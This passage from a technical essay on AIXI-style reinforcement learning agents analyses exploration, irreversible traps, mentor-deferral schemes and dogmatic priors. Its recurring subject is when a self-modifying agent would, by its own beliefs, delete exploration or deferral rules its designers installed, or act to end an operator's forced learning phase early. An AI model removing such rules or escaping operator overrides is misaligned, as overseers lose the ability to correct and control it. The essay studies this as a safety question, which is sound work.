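Always playing safe has a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent tries the other action once, at step 0, and plays safe from then on unless it received the reward of 1. With probability 1/4 the better reward is already available, and the agent collects it forever for a value of 1. Otherwise it gets nothing at step 0 and 1/2 at every later step, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The average is

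0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.

The early attempt is therefore worth making, and AIXI with this prior would not need an exploration step to make it.

Now suppose that the agent tries the other action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100. By Bayes' rule, "never" now has a probability of 102/103, which leaves 1/103, or just under 1 per cent, for all the later starting points together. One more attempt, at any later step, has a value of at most

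(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

compared with 0.5 for playing safe. Even this overstates what the attempt is worth, because it assumes that if the better reward ever comes, it has come by the time the agent tries. If the agent tried again immediately, at step 101, it would succeed only if the reward had started at exactly that step. The probability of this is about 1 in 10,600, so the attempt would have a value of 0.45005.

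Cohen and colleagues compared particular policies and did not look for the Bayes-optimal one, but it is easy to find after the failure at step 100. In any plan that includes at least one more attempt, the first such attempt loses 0.05 if the better reward never comes, and the agent cannot recover this loss later. If the reward does come, the plan gains at most 0.5 over playing safe. Weighted by the posterior, the expected loss is at least 0.0495 and the expected gain at most 0.0049. Every such plan is therefore worse than playing safe forever, and V* is exactly 0.5. By the same comparison, the agent would have given up much earlier. A failure at step 8 leaves a probability of 1/11 for all later starting points, which is already too little to justify another attempt.

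### The same agent with an exploration rate of one in ten

The paper does not consider giving this agent an exploration step that never switches off. The calculations in the rest of this part extend the example and are not Cohen and colleagues' own. Suppose that at every step after the failure at step 100, the agent has a 0.1 probability of taking whichever action it rates lower. The agent's value then depends on which environment it is in.

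If the better reward never comes, the agent gets 1/2 on nine steps out of ten and nothing on the tenth, so its value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

If the better reward is already available but the agent has not found it, let U be the agent's value. Once it finds the reward, it takes the better action nine times out of ten and the safe one otherwise, for a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Until then, each step can go one of two ways. With probability 0.9 the agent plays safe, receives 1/2 and is in the same position at the next step. With probability 0.1 it tries the other action, receives 1 and has found the reward. Since the current reward has a weight of 1 − γ = 0.1 and the future a weight of γ = 0.9,

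U = 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × U) + 0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95).

This simplifies to U = 0.1405 + 0.81U, so U = 0.1405/0.19, or about 0.74.

An agent that never explores gets 0.5 in both cases. Exploration therefore loses 0.05 in the first case and gains 0.24 in the second. If p is the probability that the better reward is already available, the two policies break even when

(1 − p) × 0.45 + p × 0.74 = 0.5,

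which gives p ≈ 17 per cent. But the agent assigns at most 1/103 to the possibility that the reward will ever come, and if it came later, exploration would gain less. By its own beliefs, then, the exploring policy is worth at most 0.453, and the exploration step loses at least 0.047.

The loss formula gives nearly the same figure with less calculation. An attempt that is almost certain to fail has a shortfall of about 0.05, the agent makes one with probability 0.1 at each step, and the discount weights γᵏ⁻ᵗ sum to 10. The loss is therefore about 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05.

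How likely the reward would have to be for exploration to break even depends on both the exploration rate and the agent's patience:

| Discount factor | One attempt | Exploration rate 0.01 | Exploration rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.99% | 2.0% | 11% |

A more patient agent needs a lower probability that the reward has arrived to justify a single attempt, because one lost reward matters less to an agent with a long future. With a discount factor of 0.99, the required probability is 0.99 per cent, and the agent's estimate of at most 0.97 per cent is just below this. With a discount factor of 0.995, the requirement drops to 0.50 per cent. An agent that failed at step 100 would then do better by trying again at some step from 208 on than by never trying again, because by then it thinks the reward is likely enough to have arrived. A sufficiently patient agent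 therefore makes this further attempt for its information value.

Patience lowers the break-even probability much less when the exploration rate is permanent. If the reward never comes, an agent with a rate of 0.1 loses a tenth of its income at every future step, and a more patient agent cares about more of those steps. However patient the agent is, the break-even probability stays above the exploration rate, so the right-hand column falls only from 17 to 11 per cent.

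### Winning in one environment and losing on average

Suppose the better reward became available at step 150, and consider two agents at step 200 that have both seen only the failure at step 100. The agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy gets 0.5 forever, while the agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 has a value of 0.74. An observer who knew the environment would rightly prefer the second agent. But the agents have only their shared evidence and prior, from which both would rightly rate the exploring policy at 0.453 or less.

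Much of the dispute over exploration steps comes from confusing these two comparisons. Asymptotic optimality concerns how an agent does in each environment separately, and AIXI can fail by that standard where an exploring agent succeeds. Premise 1 is about how an agent does on average across environments, weighted by its beliefs.

Exploration can outperform AIXI in some environments without a contrived rule. Leike proved that in any class containing all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. His proof constructs an environment that reproduces a history at which the exploring agent is more likely than AIXI to choose some action a. The environment then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes a, and 0 forever if it does not, so the exploring agent does better. AIXI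 does better in a mirror-image environment, which gives 0 forever after a and 1 forever after any other action. Since even a policy that acts at random is Pareto optimal, Leike concluded that Pareto optimality cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones.

To rank the policies, one has to weigh the environments in which AIXI wins against those in which it loses. AIXI satisfies

sum over ν of w(ν) × [V(AIXI, ν) − V(π, ν)] ≥ 0

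for every policy π, with all values taken at the start, before any observations. Hutter called this property balanced Pareto optimality. It is the optimality inequality again, written out environment by environment. Leike showed that it also amounts to having the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which is a policy's value averaged over environments with the weights w(ν). By that measure, adding an exploration step to AIXI makes it less intelligent by exactly the loss in the formula above, calculated from the first step. A different set of weights could reverse the ranking.

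Another reason not to read too much into a win in one environment is that what counts as one environment depends partly on how it is described. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* made this point in a discussion of traps, using an example in which action A leads to heaven with probability 70 per cent and to hell otherwise, while action B leads to either with probability 50 per cent. If this is a single random environment, A is the better action. But it can also be described as a mixture of deterministic environments, each of which fixes the outcome of both actions. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 15 per cent chance of an environment in which A leads to hell and B to heaven, and an agent that chose A there would seem to have made a terrible mistake. With a reward of 1 forever in heaven and 0 forever in hell, the value in the mixture is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B under either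 description.

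## Irreversible mistakes and exploration by a mentor

In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel gave three examples of actions not worth trying even once: flying downward near the ground, launching a nuclear arsenal, and overwriting one's own source code with a random string of bits. The last is a self-modification, so an exploration step that picks at random from everything the agent can do may erase the whole program, including the exploration step itself.

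The post also makes the stronger claim that endless exploration guarantees catastrophe in an environment with irreversible traps. For ε-exploration, simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an agent acts at random at one step in a hundred and has a hundred actions, one of them fatal. It takes the fatal action with probability 1/10,000 per step. Its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 100,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

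How much this matters to the agent depends on its patience. Suppose it gets 0.6 per step while it survives and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the exploration step lowers its value only from 0.6 to 0.5994, because the agent gives almost no weight to the distant steps by which it is likely to have died. With γ = 0.9999, the value falls to 0.3. A patient agent therefore has a strong reason to delete the step if it knows that the action is fatal, but if it thinks the action is harmless, it expects no such loss.

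An agent can also survive by exploring less and less. If its chance of taking the fatal action at step t is 1/(t + 1)², it survives forever with probability 1/2. But these chances add up to a finite number, so the agent almost surely stops trying the action eventually. Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent cannot survive this way.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

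The "Try Everything" lemma concerns situations that the agent can recognise and that keep coming back, such as "the plane is near the ground". For any such situation and any computable plan of finite length, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out the plan from that situation infinitely often, with probability 1.

The lemma needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value does not approach 1. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, but not over nearly all of its effective horizon. For instance, the assumption allows a reward of 1 at every second step and 0 at the others, since with γ = 0.9 the value then never exceeds 0.53.

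The proof uses the same device as Orseau's argument against AIXI, an environment that differs from the true one only in situations the agent never reaches. Suppose the agent flies downward near the ground three times, survives, and never does it again. Imagine an environment that is identical to the true one until a fourth attempt and pays a reward of 1 forever after it. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences and the same value in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, this value stays below 1 by some margin. But in the imagined environment, the agent could achieve a value of 1 every time the plane comes near the ground. The gap never closes, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

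The argument extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often but completes the plan only three times, it is infinitely often one step away from a reward that the imagined environment gives for the fourth completion.

The first theorem follows quickly from the lemma. Suppose a plan, started from a recurring situation, has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing some event. By the lemma, the agent carries out this plan infinitely often. The chance that the event has still not happened after 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue. Every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no plan started from a recurring situation still has a fixed minimum chance of causing it. This applies to harmless events as well as to the agent's destruction, however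 one defines destruction.

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the second theorem covers only situations that make up a positive share of all steps in the long run. Such an agent may avoid a danger that arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, but it will eventually try one that arises at every hundredth step.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot would have to lose a lot of ability before none of their plans could end in destruction. The formal definition also covers some agents that have lost no ability. If engineers kept improving a plane so that the chance of a fatal crash halved after every dive, that chance would eventually fall below any fixed level above zero, and the autopilot would count as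 incapacitated.

None of this contradicts the guarantees for agents such as Inq and BayesExp, because an agent in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with regret, which measures how much less an agent earns than it could have from the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in trap-free environments fall into traps in environments that have them. The theorems show that asymptotically optimal agents do too, even though asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement.

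The theorems don't apply to AIXI because it is not asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and the paper calls this reasonable. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### One trap, two descriptions

Appel thought that an experienced agent could recognise most traps without entering them. Small nuclear tests, for example, provide evidence about what firing a whole arsenal would do. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* replied that some traps give no such warning, and that whether something is a trap depends on how one divides one's uncertainty into hypotheses.

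The commenter's example was a choice between action A, with a 70 per cent chance of heaven, and action B, with a 50 per cent chance. If these chances come from a mixture of deterministic environments, an agent that knew which environment it was in would reach heaven 85 per cent of the time, so A falls short by 0.15. Learning can't reduce this shortfall, because the environments look the same until the agent has chosen. If there is a single random environment instead, A has no shortfall.

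In the commenter's physical version, quantum events look random but follow a deeper deterministic law. A gamble on such an event could be optimal for an agent that knows only quantum theory, even though an agent that knows the law would consider it suicidal. The commenter concluded that designers cannot expect an agent to almost certainly deal with all traps, but they can aim for one that acts optimally by the designers' own current beliefs.

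Both descriptions give the same expected utility, so the choice between them doesn't affect the removal argument. Redescribing the environment doesn't protect an exploring agent either. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about whether an event happens in the true environment, and it holds for both random and deterministic environments.

### Delegating to an advisor

Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI may wrongly suspect a trap and avoid a harmless action forever. Appel recommended delegative learning for this problem, which Vanessa Kosoy had developed in a series of posts and later in a paper. A delegative agent hands a decision to a human when it suspects that something might be a trap.

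*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with two environments. In the first, action *a* continues to give a reward of 1, while action *b* leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that has to choose without help will fail in one of these environments.

Kosoy therefore gave the agent an extra action, delegation. When the agent delegates, the advisor chooses an ordinary action, and the agent observes both the choice and its result. Kosoy assumed that the advisor is "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and takes a long-run optimal action with at least some minimum probability. Each of the agent's hypotheses pairs an environment with an advisor who is sane in that environment, so the advisor's choice is evidence about where the traps are. If the advisor takes *a*, the agent learns without risk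 that *a* is not a trap.

The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check. Before each action, the agent checks every hypothesis it still considers possible, and if the advisor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates to the advisor instead. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, which lets it take small calculated risks where it would otherwise have to delegate.

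Kosoy proved that the agent's loss, compared with following the best policy from the first step, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) or faster. This loss would include the full harm of falling into a trap. The number of delegations grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the loss falls to a tenth and the bound on the number of delegations rises tenfold. However, the proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and it relies on a strong assumption about the advisor. Kosoy (2017) introduced a version of this assumption in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* and called it unrealistic for humans, since the advisor must already know how to avoid every catastrophe.

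### Mentee

The agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed, Mentee, works in all computable environments. When it exploits, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, as AIXI does. When it explores, it lets a mentor choose the action. The probability of deferring at a given step is

sum over m ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ k < m of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × expected information gain}.

Here the expected information gain is how much Mentee expected, k steps ago, to learn from m steps under the mentor's control, and the designer sets the constant η. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects to learn 1 bit from a single step, that term adds 5 percentage points to the probability of deferring. The rule resembles Inq's and caps each term in the same way, but Mentee learns about the mentor's policy as well as the environment, and it never designs its own experiments.

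If Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The probability of deferring goes to zero because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, which is also why BayesExp explores less and less. Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee's estimates of the mentor's value and its own are both accurate. If the mentor's policy were better, these estimates would show it, and Mentee would change what it does.

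The guarantees do not make Mentee safe. The paper acknowledges that Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting. The second guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, and a mentor who takes over inside a trap can do no better than Mentee.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid containing walls, traps and dispensers. A dispenser paid a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor at about 7 per cent of steps. The experiment illustrates the value of a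 mentor who knows where the traps are, but it did not test Mentee with a mentor who is sometimes wrong about them.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a stricter comparison. The agent and the mentor start from the same initial state, so an agent that enters a trap keeps falling further behind. The agent asks for help in states unlike any it has seen, on the assumption that knowledge carries over between similar states. Its average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero, even with infinitely many states.

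Some such assumption is necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) showed that in general an agent must either keep asking for help forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. An agent without a mentor could instead abstain from acting whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proved that this can work, but not if every situation is very unfamiliar, because then the agent has no safe place to start exploring.

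### Would the agent keep the rule that makes it defer?

A rule that forces an agent to defer to a mentor overrides the agent's choice, just as an exploration step does. The removal argument might therefore apply to this rule too, depending on what the agent believes about the mentor.

If each of Kosoy's two environments has probability 1/2, an agent that acts alone picks the right action half the time, for a value of 0.5. If it delegates first, the advisor picks the right action and the agent can repeat it forever, for a value of 1. So the agent delegates because it expects to gain, even if asking moderately reduces its reward. It doesn't need a rule that forces it to ask, but it would lose half its value if it gave up the option.

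Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a general result of this kind. Suppose some policy, perhaps one with a built-in delegation rule, loses at most 0.001 in every environment of a class, compared with the best policy for that environment. Its average loss under any prior is then also at most 0.001. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value, so its average loss is no larger. An environment with prior probability 1/10 contributes a tenth of its loss to the average, so the Bayes-optimal policy can lose at most 0.01 there. As agents become more patient, the loss of a policy that learns the class goes to zero, and so does the loss of the Bayes-optimal policy. If delegation is needed to learn the class, the Bayes-optimal policy will delegate even without a built-in rule.

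An agent that could calculate this policy might therefore delete Kosoy's safety check and still ask for help when it mattered. The reason to write such a check into an algorithm is to save computation. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* noted that sampling methods can run in a reasonable time in cases where finding the Bayes-optimal policy would probably take too long.

Mentee's prior, by contrast, treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so the mentor's choice of an action is no evidence to Mentee that the action is safe. Mentee learns about the action only from its result, which it would also see if it took the action itself. Mentee therefore estimates that deferring is like choosing an action at random and can never be worth more than its own best action. This is the same as premise 1, with the mentor replacing the random step.

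In the gridworld, the loss would be large. Mentee's prior gives each cell equal chances of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Its expected reward from entering an unknown cell is therefore at most about

0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ −6.9

per step, even if every cell other than a trap led to a dispenser at once. Moving about among cells it knows to be empty costs nothing. Mentee also begins with no reason to think that the mentor prefers one direction to another, so it expects the mentor to walk into traps about as often as a random walker would. The designers know that the mentor never does this, but that knowledge is not in Mentee's prior. If Mentee could edit its program and judged the edit by its own beliefs, it would delete the rule that made it the best agent in the test. A prior that linked the mentor's choices to the location of the traps, as Kosoy's does, would give Mentee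 a reason to defer.

Basing the rule for deferring to a mentor on reward instead of information does not settle whether an agent would remove its own exploration steps. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers only the most probable environments that together cover a fraction β of its posterior, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws an environment and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that draw exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. If β is high enough, the agent is very unlikely to cause any event of a given complexity that has never happened before, unless the mentor causes it first.

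The restaurant agent that saw the empty dining room shows how this rule can conflict with the agent's own standard. It gives "bad" a probability of 18/19, or 94.7 per cent, which is just below β = 0.95, so it must also consider "excellent". Visiting the unknown restaurant once has a worst-case value of 0.56, so the agent stays with the known one, which is worth 0.6. Suppose it is sure that a mentor would try the unknown restaurant once and then go wherever is better. The agent draws "excellent" one time in nineteen, and under that hypothesis the mentor's plan is worth 1. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers on one in five of these draws, or about one evening in a hundred. Each time it defers, it accepts a worst case of 0.56 instead of 0.6. If it also judged changes to its program by their worst case, it would remove the rule.

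The newest agent in this line, from Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), also defers by rule. It considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large penalty, and yields to a mentor when even its best plan has a low expected value. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor in the long run, and that its own planning will not trigger a given simple event before a mentor has done so. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), an agent with an imperfect predictor makes the same decision to defer as one with an exact predictor if the exact expected value is further from the deferral threshold than a margin that grows with L. If L is 9 and the prediction error is at most 0.01, the margin is 0.1 plus any planning error.

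But an agent that expects little from its own best plan may expect no more from the mentor, and then it has no reason of its own to keep the rule. Ebtekar and Cohen give guarantees only for an agent that still has the rule, and they leave ways of preventing unsafe successor agents to future work.

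## Whose beliefs make the comparison

Premise 2 of the removal argument is that the agent judges a change to its policy by its own beliefs. The optimality inequality uses the same beliefs, because it compares policies in the mixture ξ that defines AIXI. A designer who weighs the environments differently can reach the opposite conclusion about the same two policies.

Designers have a reason to weigh exploration steps differently than the agent does. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that some priors keep AIXI from exploring at all, and they suggested adding an exploration component to reduce the problem. But an agent that can edit its own program will judge that component by the same prior it is meant to correct.

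### Predicting and acting

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of programming language, which the theory represents as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice matters little for pure prediction. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI builds on, makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of zeros and ones, and switching machines changes that limit only by a constant. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) gives a similar answer to the complaint that the prior depends on the choice of machine: different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate.

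A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a wrong belief about an action it never takes can last forever. Leike and Hutter concluded that no guarantee comparable to the predictor's can exist for AIXI.

### The dogmatic prior

Their main example makes AIXI obey any computable policy π that one cares to pick, such as "always eat at the known restaurant". The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and gives extra weight to one environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π prescribes, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ, with the same probabilities. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which the paper calls hell. The new mixture is

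ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05. Only their ratio matters, so ν has a probability of 10/11 and ξ has 1/11. Every computable environment still has some positive weight, so ξ′ is a universal mixture too, and the agent that maximises value in ξ′ is a version of AIXI.

Following π gives this agent no evidence about what would happen if it deviated. As long as it follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of ν at 10/11 no matter how many steps pass.

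If the agent keeps following π, it expects the same reward in ν as in ξ, say 0.3. If it deviates, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, for a value of at most

(10/11) × 0 + (1/11) × 1 ≈ 0.091.

Obeying is therefore the only optimal action whenever π has a value above 0.1 in ξ, so the agent may rebel only when it expects very little from π and has almost nothing to lose.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π keeps earning 1/3 on average, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. An operator could try to make the agent abandon π by withholding rewards, but a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward may keep the agent following π. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a prior under which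 AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour.

### One visit, two verdicts

The restaurant agent with the prior of 1/4 rates a visit to the unknown restaurant at 0.67 and staying away at 0.6. If it is given the dogmatic prior for "always eat at the known restaurant", with ε = 0.1, it assigns a probability of 10/11 to a single visit making every later meal worthless, wherever it eats. The visit is then worth 0.67/11, or 0.061, so the agent never goes. Even a probability of hell just above about 10.4 per cent would stop it, because the visit would then be worth less than 0.6.

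Suppose the designer holds the original beliefs and adds the rule "on the second evening, go to the unknown restaurant". The designer expects the agent's policy from that evening on to be worth 0.67 with the rule and 0.6 without it. The rule works because even a bad meal is worth 0.2, which is impossible in hell, so one dinner refutes the dogmatic hypothesis. From then on, the agent has the same beliefs as the designer.

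But on the first evening, the agent rates its policy at 0.061 with the rule and 0.6 without it, so it will delete the rule if it can do so before the second evening. This dogmatic agent expects the visit to lose 0.539, while the agent that was merely discouraged by an empty dining room expected it to lose 0.017. The dogmatic agent therefore has a far stronger reason to delete the rule, even though it needs the rule more.

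The two assessments can differ even more. AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score only if the score uses AIXI's own prior, and Leike and Hutter showed how to choose a prior under which AIXI scores poorly. Such a prior could give a weight of 99 per cent to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01. If an exploration step replaces its first action with a different one 10 per cent of the time, the score is at least 0.099. Under AIXI's own prior, the same exploration step can never raise the score.

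### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior gives all actions the same expected utility, so exploring does not lower it. The theorem is about an agent that lives for m steps and gives no weight to what happens afterwards.

Suppose the agent goes "left" or "right" every evening to one of two restaurants. Leike and Hutter modified the universal machine so that every program starts with m extra bits, one for each evening. If an evening's bit is 1, the machine swaps left and right before the choice takes effect. All strings of extra bits have the same length and so the same weight. The agent therefore thinks that either choice is equally likely to take it to either restaurant. It can't learn which choice leads to which restaurant, because one evening's bit carries no information about the next. Every policy therefore has the same value, including one that acts at random, and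 the agent has no reason to delete or keep an exploration step.

Suppose an agent lives forever and the machine scrambles its actions throughout the effective horizon of 44 steps (with γ = 0.9). The proof then also implies that the values of any two policies differ by at most 0.01 at the start. But from step 45 on, actions matter again, and an exploration step still in place can lower expected utility.

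### Building exploration into the prior

A prior can make AIXI follow a policy that explores, just as it can make AIXI follow "never explore". Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy π and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value at the start is within that margin of π's value in every environment. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, AIXI only has to copy π for 44 steps, and a strong enough dogmatic prior ensures this. π is therefore nearly optimal under that prior. Leike and Hutter pointed out that this is true even of "do nothing".

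The same is true of a computable policy that explores. The theorem covers only policies that assign a single action to each history, but a designer can meet this condition by replacing coin tosses with a pseudo-random number generator. The resulting agent explores because it expects hell if it does not. Premise 1 is then false as long as the agent expects enough from π, because the agent rates exploring best. The agent also has no separate exploration rule to delete.

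AIXI with added exploration is not a computable policy, though, because AIXI is not computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and always eventually settle on the right one. The paper also gives a limit computable version that comes within any chosen ε of the optimal value.

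A finite lookup table gets around this obstacle in principle. It would list what AIXI with added exploration does after every history of up to 43 steps, and the policy could take arbitrary actions from step 45 on. Any finite table is computable, and with γ = 0.9 the change in later behaviour affects the value at the start by at most 0.01. But with ten possible responses per step, the table would need more than 10⁴³ entries, and nobody has a general method for filling them in.

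A less clumsy prior would predict punishment only for missed exploration. Leike and Hutter did not consider this, but their proof still applies. The designer writes a computable schedule of exploratory actions, and ν copies ξ until the agent misses one. The agent can plan as it likes between the scheduled actions. For example, suppose the agent that saw the empty dining room gives a probability of 10/11 to "hell, unless I visit the unknown restaurant on the second evening". It rates the visit at 0.583, as before, but staying away is now worth only 0.6/11, or about 0.055. So the agent visits, and it would refuse any edit that made it stay at home.

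So a designer can build exploration into a universal prior, but the agent then holds a belief that the designer thinks is false. That belief forces dangerous exploration as readily as useful exploration. The agent will take an action that ξ rates at 0.12, because it expects at most 0.091 from disobeying. The arrangement is also fragile. If a program error makes the agent miss a scheduled visit and the agent still gets a decent meal, it knows that ν is false. It then has only the beliefs in ξ, which give it the usual reason to skip the rest of the schedule.

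### The search for a natural prior

It would be better to give the agent a prior that the designer believes. Leike and Hutter regarded the machines behind their two bad priors as unnatural, but they had no definition of a natural one. They described a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable probability distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

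Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with a short translating program. The dogmatic machine does well on this test. For ε = 0.1, it needs at most 4 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The reference machine needs a translating program about as long as the combined descriptions of the reference machine, π and ε, which is short if π is as simple as "do nothing". The indifference machine needs up to m extra bits, or 44 in the example above. Leike and Hutter also objected that the test only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

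Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid an arbitrary choice, because the weights in the average are as arbitrary as the original choice of machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that, for sequence prediction, the averages that include every universal machine form the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. This also matters for premise 2, because an agent that is unsure which prior to hold and averages over the candidates has another prior, and it will judge its exploration step by that one.

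### Three proposals from a forum discussion

Leike and Hutter's result prompted a long discussion on LessWrong about what to do instead. The original poster wanted to find the minimum exploration rate an agent needs. An agent that tries everything would learn everything if it survived, but it would almost certainly kill itself, while the dogmatic AIXI survives and learns nothing. The poster thought that choosing a rate that works for most priors might be easier than ensuring that a prior leads to enough exploration, but called this "just an impression".

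One commenter replied that the right amount of exploration depends on the prior. Suppose two physical theories fit all the evidence, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. If life is worth 0.6 now and would be worth 0.8 after a successful experiment, the experiment is worthwhile only if the first theory's probability is below 1/4. A fixed exploration rate can't take that probability into account. The commenter therefore wanted an ordinary expected utility maximiser with a better prior, which would explore where people would think it reasonable and would need no minimum rate.

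The post's author answered that changing the exploration rate and changing the prior are equivalent in theory. Another commenter disagreed because AIXI is deterministic and the usual exploration schemes are random. The advocate of a better prior added that a prior can make an agent explore more after some observations and less after others, which a single exploration rate cannot do.

Another participant denied that there is one correct prior and proposed an initial learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions. In the restaurant example, one forced dinner is enough to refute the dogmatic prior. The advocate of a better prior asked how the operator would know when to stop. The agent might give a large weight to an environment just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no training phase could safely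 test that. The proponent of the learning phase replied that a mathematically correct prior would not be enough either. An agent with limited computing power could not work out everything the prior implies, so its initial beliefs would differ somewhat from the correct ones and it would still have to learn.

Self-modification affects these proposals differently. A minimum exploration rate is a rule in the agent's program, so the removal argument applies to it directly. A better prior adds no exploration rule that the agent could remove. In a learning phase, the operator controls the override from outside the program, so the agent cannot simply delete it. But by the agent's beliefs, the forced actions lower expected utility just as an exploration step does, so it would have a reason to take any action that could end the phase early.

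### Disagreement without error

A designer and an agent can disagree about deleting an exploration step even if neither has an extreme prior. In the empty dining room example, the second-evening rule gains 0.4 if the unknown restaurant is excellent and loses 0.04 if it is bad, so the rule is worth keeping if the probability of "excellent" is above 1/11. The agent's probability fell from 1/4 to 1/19, so it now expects to do better by deleting the rule.

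Suppose the designer saw the same empty room but started from a prior of 1/2. Bayes' rule gives the designer a posterior of 1/7, at which the policy with the exploration rule is worth 0.623, so the designer wants to keep the rule. The designer and the agent agree about what would happen in each environment and about how likely an excellent restaurant is to be empty at eight o'clock. Both have updated correctly. They differ only in their priors, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

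If the designer had also started from 1/4, both the designer and the agent would have seen the rule as a mistake. A designer who shares the agent's prior and trusts its calculations has no reason to add exploration to raise expected utility. Such a designer might still add it to achieve asymptotic optimality. BayesExp, for example, is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever universal machine defines its prior.

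The criticism of the dogmatic agent in the LessWrong discussion applies to the choice of prior, not to the agent's reasoning from it. One participant asked why the agent's behaviour should count as stupid, since it might really be too dangerous to find out whether hell exists. The answer was that someone had constructed the prior to make hell unnaturally probable. A commenter in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* made a related point about updateless agents, which choose their policy by the beliefs they start with. Such an agent may end up badly off, but it could not predict this from its own prior, under which its policy looks best.

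The disagreement can shrink if the agent treats the designer's opinion as evidence. Suppose the agent believes that designers install a second-evening rule three times as often when the unknown restaurant is excellent as when it is bad. Finding the rule in its program then raises its probability of "excellent" from 1/19 to 1/7, which matches the designer's, and it keeps the rule. An agent that believes the rule is unrelated to the restaurant's quality stays at 1/19 and deletes the rule.

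## Whether the agent foresees its own exploration

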